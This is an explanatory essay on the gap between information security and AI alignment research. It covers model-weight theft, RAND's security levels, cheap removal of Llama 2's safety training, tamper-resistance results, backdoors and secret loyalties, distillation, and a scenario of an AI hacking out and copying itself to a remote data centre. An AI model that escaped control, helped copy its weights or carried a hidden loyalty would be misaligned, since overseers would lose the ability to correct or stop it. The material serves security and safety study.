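# Why information security was left out of AI alignment research and careers

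## Information security, model weights and alignment research

Information security is the protection of information and computer systems from unauthorised access, use, change or destruction. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims, and respect the limits, that their developers intend. A developer can test a model for hidden faults, correct its behaviour, watch how people use it or switch it off only if it controls that copy of the model. Nearly every plan for aligning a powerful model therefore assumes that the developer keeps control of it. For years, however, alignment researchers mostly left the protection of models to IT departments or to colleagues in policy, and few counted it as safety research. The reasons lie in research agendas, publishing habits, career programmes and the way AI companies organise themselves. People still disagree about whether the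 separation was a mistake or an ordinary division of labour.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, using a program that gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. When someone types a question, a computer calculates the answer from the question and the weights using ordinary arithmetic. The weights contain what the model has learned. For the most capable models, they take up terabytes, which is large for a file but still fits on a few hard drives.

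A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because it is the same list of numbers. The owner still has the original after someone copies it, may never notice, and cannot take the copy back. Whoever holds the copy can run the model and retrain it.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training, which is far larger than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together,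 but this is much less information. Many employees have to know it, and an engineer can memorise it.

Stolen weights soon become outdated as newer models overtake them. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said this matters if the worry is economic competition between countries, though a theft might still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will do something terrible with the model, he said, it matters little that the victim has a better one a few months later.

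### Theft, misuse and open release

Weight theft is copying a model's weights without the developer's authorisation. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep the model on their own servers, where it processes customers' text and sends back only the answers. A company statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* says the reason for this arrangement is to keep weights and source code under control. Weight theft differs from misuse, such as a customer persuading the model to help with a crime. In a case of misuse, the lab can still see the exchange, close the account and retrain the model, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy.

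Some developers openly release their weights for anyone to download. This involves no theft, but the developer still loses control of the weights, and as RAND points out, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation produces an imitation of a model without removing the original weights from the lab. RAND still lists it as an attack route because its scope includes mimicking the weights as well as copying them.

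The boundary between information security and alignment is less clear. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three separate scenarios for the US government: a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons, and an AI system escapes human control. In the third, the company's safety staff fear that the model will hack its way out of the research network and copy itself to a remote data centre, which would be both an alignment failure and a security breach.

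### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something, and it is lost when a model's weights are stolen. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. An attacker who tampers with a model's training might plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase and then does what the attacker wants. Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it. If a lab uses a separate program to monitor the model's outputs for signs of trouble, an attacker who disables that program leaves the model unmonitored without stealing or altering it.

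In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes much the same threats, which he calls theft, malicious modification and sabotage. He uses the backdoor to explain why commercial self-interest will not produce enough security. If a foreign government plants one for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not.

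The two fields are closest on integrity. A backdoored model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and alignment researchers look for such aims whatever their source. RAND's report covers only confidentiality and leaves integrity and availability to later work. Keeping the weights secret can also make a service less available. Under the strictest protection RAND describes, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a running service.

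### RAND's catalogue of attacks and its five levels

RAND based its report largely on interviews with 32 experts. Twelve were information security specialists from government and industry, fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. With their help, the team sorted attackers into five levels by skill and resources and listed 38 ways attackers could reach the weights. It included a method if it found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

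The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences. The scores are informed opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND calls the scores a conceptual "center of mass".

The attack routes fall into nine categories. Four are common in computer crime: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, using other people's credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a less secure copy. One category covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The remaining four go beyond ordinary hacking and cover access to isolated networks and leaked signals, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and pressure on people through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. Excellent defences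 against one category do not protect a lab against another. Opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on the last four categories, and disagreement grew as the attackers became more capable.

The experts did agree that insiders are a serious danger, since someone with legitimate access could steal, leak or sabotage. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how large the risk can be. If a lab lets 50 employees read the weights, and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. Even without these simplifications, every additional person with full access adds to the risk, however trustworthy the staff are.

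RAND derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the grades of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and adds measures to block routes that attackers at that level, but not at lower levels, could plausibly use.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and logs for the weights; multifactor login; a yearly internal review |
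| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with strong encryption; a watch on all copies; outside testing; responders on call day and night |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that hinders copying; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights on physically separate machines; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a security team with power to overrule product managers; four independent layers |
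| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or purpose-built hardware that cannot output the weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In this scheme, an independent layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. The requirement for independent layers grows with the level because state attackers (hacking or espionage operations that a government runs or backs) can exploit many software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

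The hardware limit at SL4 helps the defender because the weights are so large. RAND suggests capping the data that leaves the protected machines each year at a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5%. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to get out. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use.

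Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over some details of SL3. On the higher levels, a few believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND's definitions are correspondingly cautious. Systems at the four lower levels "can likely" thwart the attackers specified for their level, whereas a system at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to do so. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and says they are not a complete standard.

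RAND judged that labs could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored places and cutting the number of people with access. In 2024 nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, as SL5 requires. RAND wrote that developing and installing the necessary measures, probably with help from national security agencies, might take "e.g., five years", which was an example of a long time rather than a forecast. Nevo later wrote only that the United States would be "years away" from such protection if it needed it tomorrow. By his account, the labs' published commitments stopped well short of it.

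Others have since tried to shorten the wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to write a standard for the top level. In a talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders said it had around 40 people from across the industry and aimed to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first revision of such a standard. Two months later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five-level approach to the methods and know-how behind the models. These are harder to guard because a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

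### Two professions

Alignment researchers mostly come from machine learning, though some are mathematicians or philosophers. They work in the safety teams of frontier labs, in universities and in small non-profits. They build their reputations by publishing, for example, training methods that reduce some bad behaviour, tests that expose it, or ways to interpret what happens inside a network. Information security people more often come from software engineering, system administration, the armed forces or intelligence services. Nearly every large organisation needs them, so AI labs compete with banks, cloud providers and governments to hire them. Much of the best security work never becomes public. For SL4, RAND recommends that labs also treat the details of how they protect the weights as sensitive.

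The security experience RAND asks for is far from the training of alignment researchers, and a doctorate in machine learning does not provide it. At SL3, a lab's security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and include someone with first-hand experience of operations like those run by capable states. At SL4, it should have about 100 people, at least ten of them with that background. Security specialists and alignment researchers did know each other, though. In its acknowledgements, RAND thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both prominent in alignment research, and Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer.

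A security team succeeds if it stops attackers or catches them early, and an alignment team succeeds if a model behaves as intended, including in situations nobody tested. In both fields, a year without visible failures is weak evidence of success. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may hide a dangerous capability.

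Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need its weights, while security staff want as few people as possible to have them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects that at SL5, research needing direct access to the weights will move to the isolated network, where several people must approve anything that leaves.

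## What the theft of a model does to its alignment

Alignment training teaches a model to serve a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow, and limits what it will do for that principal. A frontier lab's chatbot, for instance, works for customers on the lab's terms and refuses to help them write malware. The weights store both behaviours, but nothing in them ties those behaviours to the lab. A thief who copies the weights gets both behaviours and can change them.

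### A change of principal

Suppose a developer has solved alignment completely, so its model does what the developer wants and stays within the limits the developer set. Someone then copies the weights to their own data centre. The thief now writes the instructions and controls everything else the model receives, so the model has no reliable way to detect that someone else is in control. Its limits still hold at first, but many harmful tasks look exactly like legitimate ones. For example, a request to find security holes in a program may come from the program's maker or from someone who wants to break in.

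A thief can retrain the model to remove any limits that get in the way. The thief also escapes every safeguard outside the weights, including the lab's monitoring, its usage rules, and its worries about lawsuits and regulators. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from the courts of the country it stole from, and a gang that committed a serious crime to get a model has no reason to follow the terms of use.

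Theft also does damage when alignment is unfinished. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) argues that most plans for aligning advanced AI need a very cautious developer. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people might misuse AI. His example is OpenAI's "superalignment" plan, which relied on AI systems of roughly human ability to do alignment research. The same systems could also work on making AI more powerful, and which they do depends only on the developer's restraint. Methods of "AI control", for getting useful work out of a model that may not be aligned, have the same weakness because somebody has to choose to apply them.

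Ladish doubts that a thief would. The people willing to steal a powerful model are a selected group, likely to be under pressure, and he thinks they might simply race ahead with it. This is a judgement about motives, and no data supports it. There could be exceptions, such as a government that steals a model mainly to find out what it can do. But the argument only requires that thieves tend to rush, and it would be odd if the people willing to steal a model were more patient than others.

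Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has stated the conclusion most broadly. In an interview extract in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he said that almost every story of the future going well has a part in which "no evil person steals the AI weights and goes and does evil stuff". Read literally, this is close to a truism, since a future in which someone caused a catastrophe with stolen weights would not have gone well. He added, more substantively, that weight security matters whichever AI danger one worries about, including misalignment and weapons, and that it will not happen by itself, because keeping out a state attacker is extremely hard.

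### How cheaply safety training came off Llama 2

Researchers can study how theft would affect a frontier model's alignment by experimenting on models whose developers have released the weights. This gives them the same access that a thief would have.

Before releasing Llama 2-Chat in 2023, Meta trained it to refuse harmful requests, hiring more than 350 people for the first of three stages of safety training alone. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid this work on the version with 13 billion weights for less than $200. They estimate that Meta spent about $553,000 on computing time to train that version, and nearly $5 million for the whole Llama 2 family.

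The original model refused 99% of a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, and the retrained model refused 2%. When given three attempts at each instruction, the retrained model refused none. The set was repetitive (24 of the instructions were variations on how to build a bomb), so the team wrote 783 more in seven categories, from cybercrime to planning a murder. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The retrained model complied with about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of requests for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight tests of general ability. The team did not release the retrained model's weights, the training data or the method.

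A model that complies with a harmful request may still lack the ability to do it well, and Gade and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how much harm Llama 2 could do. They had shown that the model's safety limits could be removed without removing its abilities. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) found the same for a larger model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, again spending less than $200 and cutting refusals on the 783 prompts from 744 to 5. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of hours on a graphics processor in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

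### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

If a developer could build limits that no later owner can remove, theft would matter much less. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, mostly for openly released models. A thief has the same powers as someone who downloads an open model, so the results also apply to stolen models.

Results from tests of tampering are mostly discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some ordinary retraining for harmless purposes. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version whose score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer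 was. All 21 models, including five with special defences, could be pushed above 0.74.

The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and none of them withstood a full-strength attack. The best-known defence lowered the worst score of a defended model by 0.12, but that model's knowledge score had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some defences did help against a deliberately weakened attack, in one case cutting the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might be useful against careless users, but a thief can choose to use the full-strength attack. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, and the defences all worked by making the model refuse. A few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

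OpenAI ran a similar test on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while the model kept its abilities.

Newer defences have improved on this without solving the problem. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly simulates long malicious retraining and teaches the model to stay safe despite the resulting changes. In the main tests, on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, between 16% and 71% of harmful requests succeeded after retraining, depending on the attacker's data and the test, compared with 25% to 76% for ordinary safety training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026),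 another training method made models safer, but retraining on 400 conversations erased that improvement, even when all the conversations were harmless. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that the field has no reliable way to certify that an aligned model stays aligned after someone else retrains it.

The most durable safeguard so far works by keeping the model ignorant. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power and did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. (A step is one small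 adjustment of the weights.)

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the texts, but not for propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests or to follow a set of principles. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other teams that filtered out toxic text got no such protection. If they are right, a developer can keep certain facts out of a model that might be stolen, but has no comparable way to make the model keep its principles after a theft.

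The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. 10,000 steps of retraining is also a modest barrier, because an attacker who can manage 100 steps can manage thousands more at little extra cost. Finding good data to retrain on may be harder. The researchers used the biology part of a larger collection of texts and test questions, and the whole collection had cost more than $200,000 to make. OpenAI tried a milder filter on gpt-oss, roughly halving some of the biology data, and saw no substantial effect on the model's ability in biology.

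### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the security of the weights can matter to someone who cares only about alignment. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, *q* the chance that someone steals the model, and *h* the chance that a theft ends in a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened. A safe outcome requires that alignment succeeds and that no theft ends in catastrophe, so its chance is

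*a*(1 − *qh*).

With *a* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8, this comes to 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. The developer can either raise the chance of alignment from 0.8 to 0.9 or halve the chance of theft to 0.25.

| Chance that a theft ends in catastrophe (*h*) | No improvement | Better alignment (*a* = 0.9) | Better security (*q* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
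| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.78 |

Better security helps more than better alignment if theft is very dangerous, and less if theft is mostly harmless. The two improvements are worth the same when *qh*, the combined chance of a theft and a resulting catastrophe, is 0.2. In the top row, even perfect alignment (*a* = 1) would give only 0.6, less than the 0.64 from halving the chance of theft.

The calculation assumes that alignment and theft are independent, but they may not be. A model that reliably does what its owner wants is more attractive to steal than an erratic one, which would make *q* rise with *a*. But *q* could also fall as *a* rises, because a misaligned model might help to copy itself out of the lab, and a lab that is careful about alignment may also be careful about security. The example also ignores that raising alignment by ten percentage points and halving the risk of theft could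 take very different amounts of money and time, and the formula doesn't address who should do the work.

The disagreement depends largely on *h*. Someone who thinks security is a side issue for alignment must believe that theft is unlikely or that a stolen model would rarely turn a safe outcome into a catastrophe.

### Tampering and secret loyalties

A model can also come to serve a different principal without being stolen. An insider or intruder who can alter the training can give the model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the developer and its customers while covertly serving someone else. This compromises the integrity of the weights but not their confidentiality. The developer's monitoring, usage rules and legal duties remain in place, but they apply to a model that works for another party.

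Attackers can tamper with a model during alignment training by poisoning the data that teaches it how to behave, so the *Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* calls the alignment stage "both a defense and a target". In the 80,000 Hours collection, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that secret loyalties deserve more worry than they get. Allan Dafoe, another guest, discusses using a backdoor defensively, with a lab planting one in its own model to protect against theft.

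A developer that knows what is wrong with its model has a fair chance of repairing it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They then trained the models to stop cheating, using a new method in which the model practises recovering from answers that have already started to go wrong. On the larger of two models, the hint changed 70% of otherwise correct answers to the hinted wrong one before the repair, and 2% after it. In most settings the repair also survived later training better than the standard methods did, though on the smaller model an ordinary correction lasted longer under heavy retraining on the cheating data.

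But the team knew which behaviour it was looking for. Someone designing a secret loyalty would take care that nobody knew what to look for, and a developer has to find a fault before it can train it away.

### Distillation and open-weight models as substitutes

Someone who wants a model's capabilities might not need to steal it. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a US warning about distillation, which requires only customer access, through one account or a great many. Whoever does the distilling chooses which outputs to imitate and does the training, so the original model's limits won't necessarily carry over. The resulting model has a new principal, much as a stolen one would.

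Distillation is an imperfect substitute for stealing the weights. The imitation may be worse than the original, and the attacker has to keep querying the model on the lab's servers, where the lab can notice the pattern and close the accounts. Stealing the weights gives the attacker the whole model at once, to use where the lab can't see. Still, a lab that secured its weights but ignored distillation would leave attackers another way to copy its model.

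Open-weight models are the more serious challenge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the best of them trail the best closed models by "only several months". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates 6 to 12 months, and Bengio and colleagues estimate less than a year. If a terrorist group can wait half a year and download a model as good as one it would otherwise have to steal, the theft changes little. In the worked example, *h* is then low, because it counts only catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened.

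If someone can cause a catastrophe with an open model, they don't need to steal a lab's model to do it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that weight security deserves a high priority. It also limits what the lab's alignment work can achieve, because aligning its own model, even perfectly, does not restrain someone else's open one.

How much a theft would add depends on the gap between closed and open models at the time, which can be modest. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous in biology as they could. It still trailed the company's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, though the two did about equally well on a set of outside tests. A gap of a few months might matter more if AI progress is fast, or if the stolen model is the first that can do some particular kind of harm.

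### Computing power, skill and a lead of months

Stolen weights are useless without the hardware to run them and people who know how. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but assumed that this attacker could not have trained such a model from scratch. Theft is worth most to this kind of actor because it supplies the one part they could not produce.

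The requirement does rule out many people. Bengio and colleagues note that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove the safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated actors. But anyone who can get past a frontier lab's defences probably has the technical skill already, and a state attacker also has money. By the time of the Llama 2 experiments, people had already posted versions of several models with the limits removed, and someone who downloads one of those doesn't need to know anything about retraining.

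Computing power is a firmer constraint, though mainly on scale. A thief with limited hardware can run a few copies of a frontier model, which may be enough to get help with a weapon. Speeding up a country's research would take many thousands of copies and far more hardware, so the developer could keep a large advantage in research after a theft.

The remaining objection is that a lab needs only enough security to stay ahead, not perfect security. Karnofsky, in the 80,000 Hours extract, largely agrees. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a huge effort might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. Karnofsky replied that even well-funded people fail at difficult things, and that a few failed attempts could delay the thief by months. With very powerful systems, a developer could do a lot in that time, and might have a better model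 before the old one was stolen.

This supports spending on security, because security creates the delay. It also means that security only has to slow attackers down, not stop every one of them. Whether the months are enough depends on how the developer uses them and what the thief wants. A lead helps a lab that uses it to test its next model or prepare defences against the stolen one. It does little against a thief who means to do something terrible as soon as the model is running, and Nevo saw little comfort in the victim having a better model in that case. Karnofsky added that stealing a model unnoticed is harder than stealing it, and that a state that expects to be caught and punished may decide not to try.

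## What "security" meant in AI safety research agendas

Since 2015, several groups of researchers have written agendas listing the AI safety problems they want others to work on. All the main agendas discuss security in some form. For most of that time, "security" meant using AI to defend other computers or stopping people from tricking an AI system. Preventing model theft didn't get its own heading until 2024.

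### Manipulation, accidents and abuse

In 2015, after a conference on the future of AI, more than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of such research and divided the computer science part into four areas. Verification meant proving that a system has certain formal properties, validity meant making sure that a system with those properties does nothing unwanted, and control meant making sure that people can still correct a system once it is running. Security meant preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".

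For the near future, they wanted fewer exploitable flaws in the software underneath AI systems, citing Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that went unnoticed for years. They also wanted machine learning tools that detect intruders, analyse malware and find weaknesses in code. For the long term, they suggested research on "containers", closed environments for AI systems that might behave badly. Security researchers would then have to defend against attacks from inside a system as well as from outside.

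They did not mention theft of the AI system, and their definition does not easily cover it. Manipulating a system means changing what it does, but copying its weights leaves the original unchanged. In security engineering terms, the definition covers integrity but not confidentiality. Better software would also have kept out some thieves, but only as a side effect.

There was also much less to steal in 2015. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that early research on AI security assumed narrow models that did one limited task inside a larger system, such as recognising images or detecting fraud.

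The next agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), was narrower. It covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when developers choose the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. It illustrated its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. Nobody in these examples is trying to misuse the robot. If someone stole the robot and it cleaned the thief's house as intended, that would not be an accident in this sense, because nothing in the design would have gone wrong.

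Amodei and his co-authors chose this boundary deliberately. They said they strongly supported work on security, privacy, fairness and policy, but wanted to present a few problems that were ready for experiments. Near the end they listed security among the "related problems", as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. They also noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, as their own title did. A newcomer who learned the field from this paper would have seen security as a related but separate subject.

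A footnote separates security from abuse. Under "security", an adversary attacks a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition program. Under "abuse", an adversary controls the system and uses it to attack others, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into websites. Weight theft involves both, because the thief attacks a legitimate developer and then has a system to use against other people. But neither criminal in the footnote's examples steals a system, and a researcher could have worked on either problem for years without having to ask how an attacker might take one from its owner.

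Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticised the boundary on different grounds. They compared three of the five problems with real failures. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber could check afterwards whether its test drivers had been paying attention, but managers rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety researchers concentrate on what a developer controls in the design, such as the reward and the training conditions, and overlook engineering practice and organisations. They do not discuss theft, but their criticism applies well to it, because whether someone can steal a model depends on a company's logins, staff and habits and hardly at all on the training objective.

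### Why adversarial examples suited machine learning

Researchers who did study the security of machine learning spent much of their effort on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the standard version, a model *f* correctly gives an image *x* the label *y*, and the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, while ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*.

The second condition limits the size of the change. With *p* = ∞, for instance, no pixel may change by more than *ε*, which researchers usually set so low that a person would hardly notice it. A model is robust in this sense if it still gives the right label after the worst change an attacker can find within the limit.

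*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave adversarial robustness a prominent place but warned against concentrating on attacks that make only small changes to an input. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. A malicious program, for example, has to get past the detector but doesn't have to resemble a harmless program.

But the simplified version was convenient to work on. Anyone could download a model and a set of labelled images, try an attack on their own computer and report the result as a percentage. Others could repeat the experiment or break a proposed defence, and either result could become a paper. RobustBench provided a standard benchmark for comparing defences.

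Lab security is harder to study because the system to be tested is a company's working network, which outsiders may not attack without permission. A company that finds a hole in its defences has good reason not to disclose it, and a method that works on one company's systems may tell researchers little about another's. As a result, RAND's catalogue of attacks is based largely on interviews and expert scores. Gekker and colleagues note that publicly disclosed attacks are only a fraction of those that take place, particularly against valuable targets such as frontier AI systems. They also write that machine learning researchers are trained to think in terms of evaluations, benchmarks and scaling laws, while security practitioners are trained to analyse a particular system and demonstrate how to break into it.

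The agendas covered problems chosen with their readers in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues say they focus on empirical machine learning research because they expect most of their readers to be machine learning researchers. That focus is reasonable for such readers, but it excludes any problem whose solution consists mainly of vetting staff, redesigning hardware or deciding who may open which file.

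Adversarial robustness also had the advantage of bearing directly on alignment. Developers often train a model using scores from a second model, which has learned to rate behaviour. Training pushes the first model towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that the second model rates highly by mistake. This is similar to an attacker's search for adversarial examples, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that learned goals must be adversarially robust. An alignment researcher could therefore study attacks and defences as part of alignment research.

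Some of this research depended on weight security without addressing it. Many attacks require full access to the network, while others require only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system may be practical to defend if its developer never releases it and attackers can only query it. But a thief who copies the weights can develop attacks in private with full access to the network, then use them on the copy the developer is still running.

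### One sentence in 2021

Security comes up in two other parts of the 2021 agenda. Backdoors appear under monitoring, such as one that makes a face recognition system open a building to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Cybersecurity appears under "systemic safety", which concerns the surroundings in which people use AI. There, Hendrycks and colleagues write that some systems may be "private or unsuitable for proliferation" and will therefore need to run on secure computers.

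This sentence states the case for weight security three years before RAND's report, but the research directions that follow it concern machine learning tools for defending computers in general. These tools would detect intruders, spot malicious code and write patches. They could help an AI lab or a bank, but a reader of the list would not learn that the lab's own weights needed special protection.

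Still, the sentence suggests that AI safety researchers knew theft was a problem. People worried about catastrophic risks also called for more security specialists in 2019 and again in 2022. Researchers seem to have considered preventing theft someone else's work. That was easier to justify in 2016, when models did narrow tasks, than after 2020, when GPT-3 showed how general a single model could be.

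### The security mindset

Alignment researchers did borrow an important idea from computer security in these years, the "security mindset", which is the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail as well as how it is meant to work. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, applied the idea to AI in two essays written as dialogues.

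Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia". An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. Someone with the security mindset tries to make the system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible, so that the system withstands even attacks nobody has imagined. For example, an engineer who worries that someone will steal the password file might hide or encrypt it. A better design stores only scrambled versions of the passwords that are hard to reverse, so a thief who gets the file still does not have the passwords.

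The parallel with alignment does not need a human attacker. A capable AI system that searches through a great many possible actions may find a rare one that satisfies its stated goal but is disastrous for everybody. The search finds the weak point in the design, as an attacker would, even though nobody means harm. A developer should therefore not trust an alignment plan merely because nobody has yet found a flaw in it.

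The essays offered alignment researchers a way to examine a design. Securing an organisation also takes other skills, including deciding who may copy the model weights, vetting those people, and detecting when a large file is sent outside the organisation. Someone can be very good at finding hidden assumptions in a training method without knowing how to do any of this. Still, researchers who looked for hidden assumptions across a whole company would soon have thought of weight theft.

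Hendrycks and colleagues drew on security in much the same way. They pointed out that the internet was designed as an academic tool with neither safety nor security in mind, and that decades of patches had left its protection incomplete and increasingly complex. They argued from this that work on AI safety should start early. The argument also applies to the computers on which labs keep their models, but they did not use it for that.

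### Weight theft on the agenda

By 2023, advice on avoiding AI catastrophes included protecting model weights and research secrets. Labs were advised to screen recruits, hire top security professionals and pay for outside audits. They were also told that they might eventually have to match the security of the best government agencies, since states could be among the attackers. This advice was for managers, like the advice to appoint a chief risk officer, and it did not give researchers a security problem to work on.

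*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical work that helps people make and enforce rules for AI. It defines security as measures to protect the components of AI systems from unauthorised access, use or tampering. Under the heading "Prevention of Model Theft", it lists two open problems, which are securing the weights adequately against both insiders and outsiders, and defending against people who try to reconstruct a model from its answers or from leaked signals. The discussion draws heavily on RAND's report, which had appeared a few months earlier.

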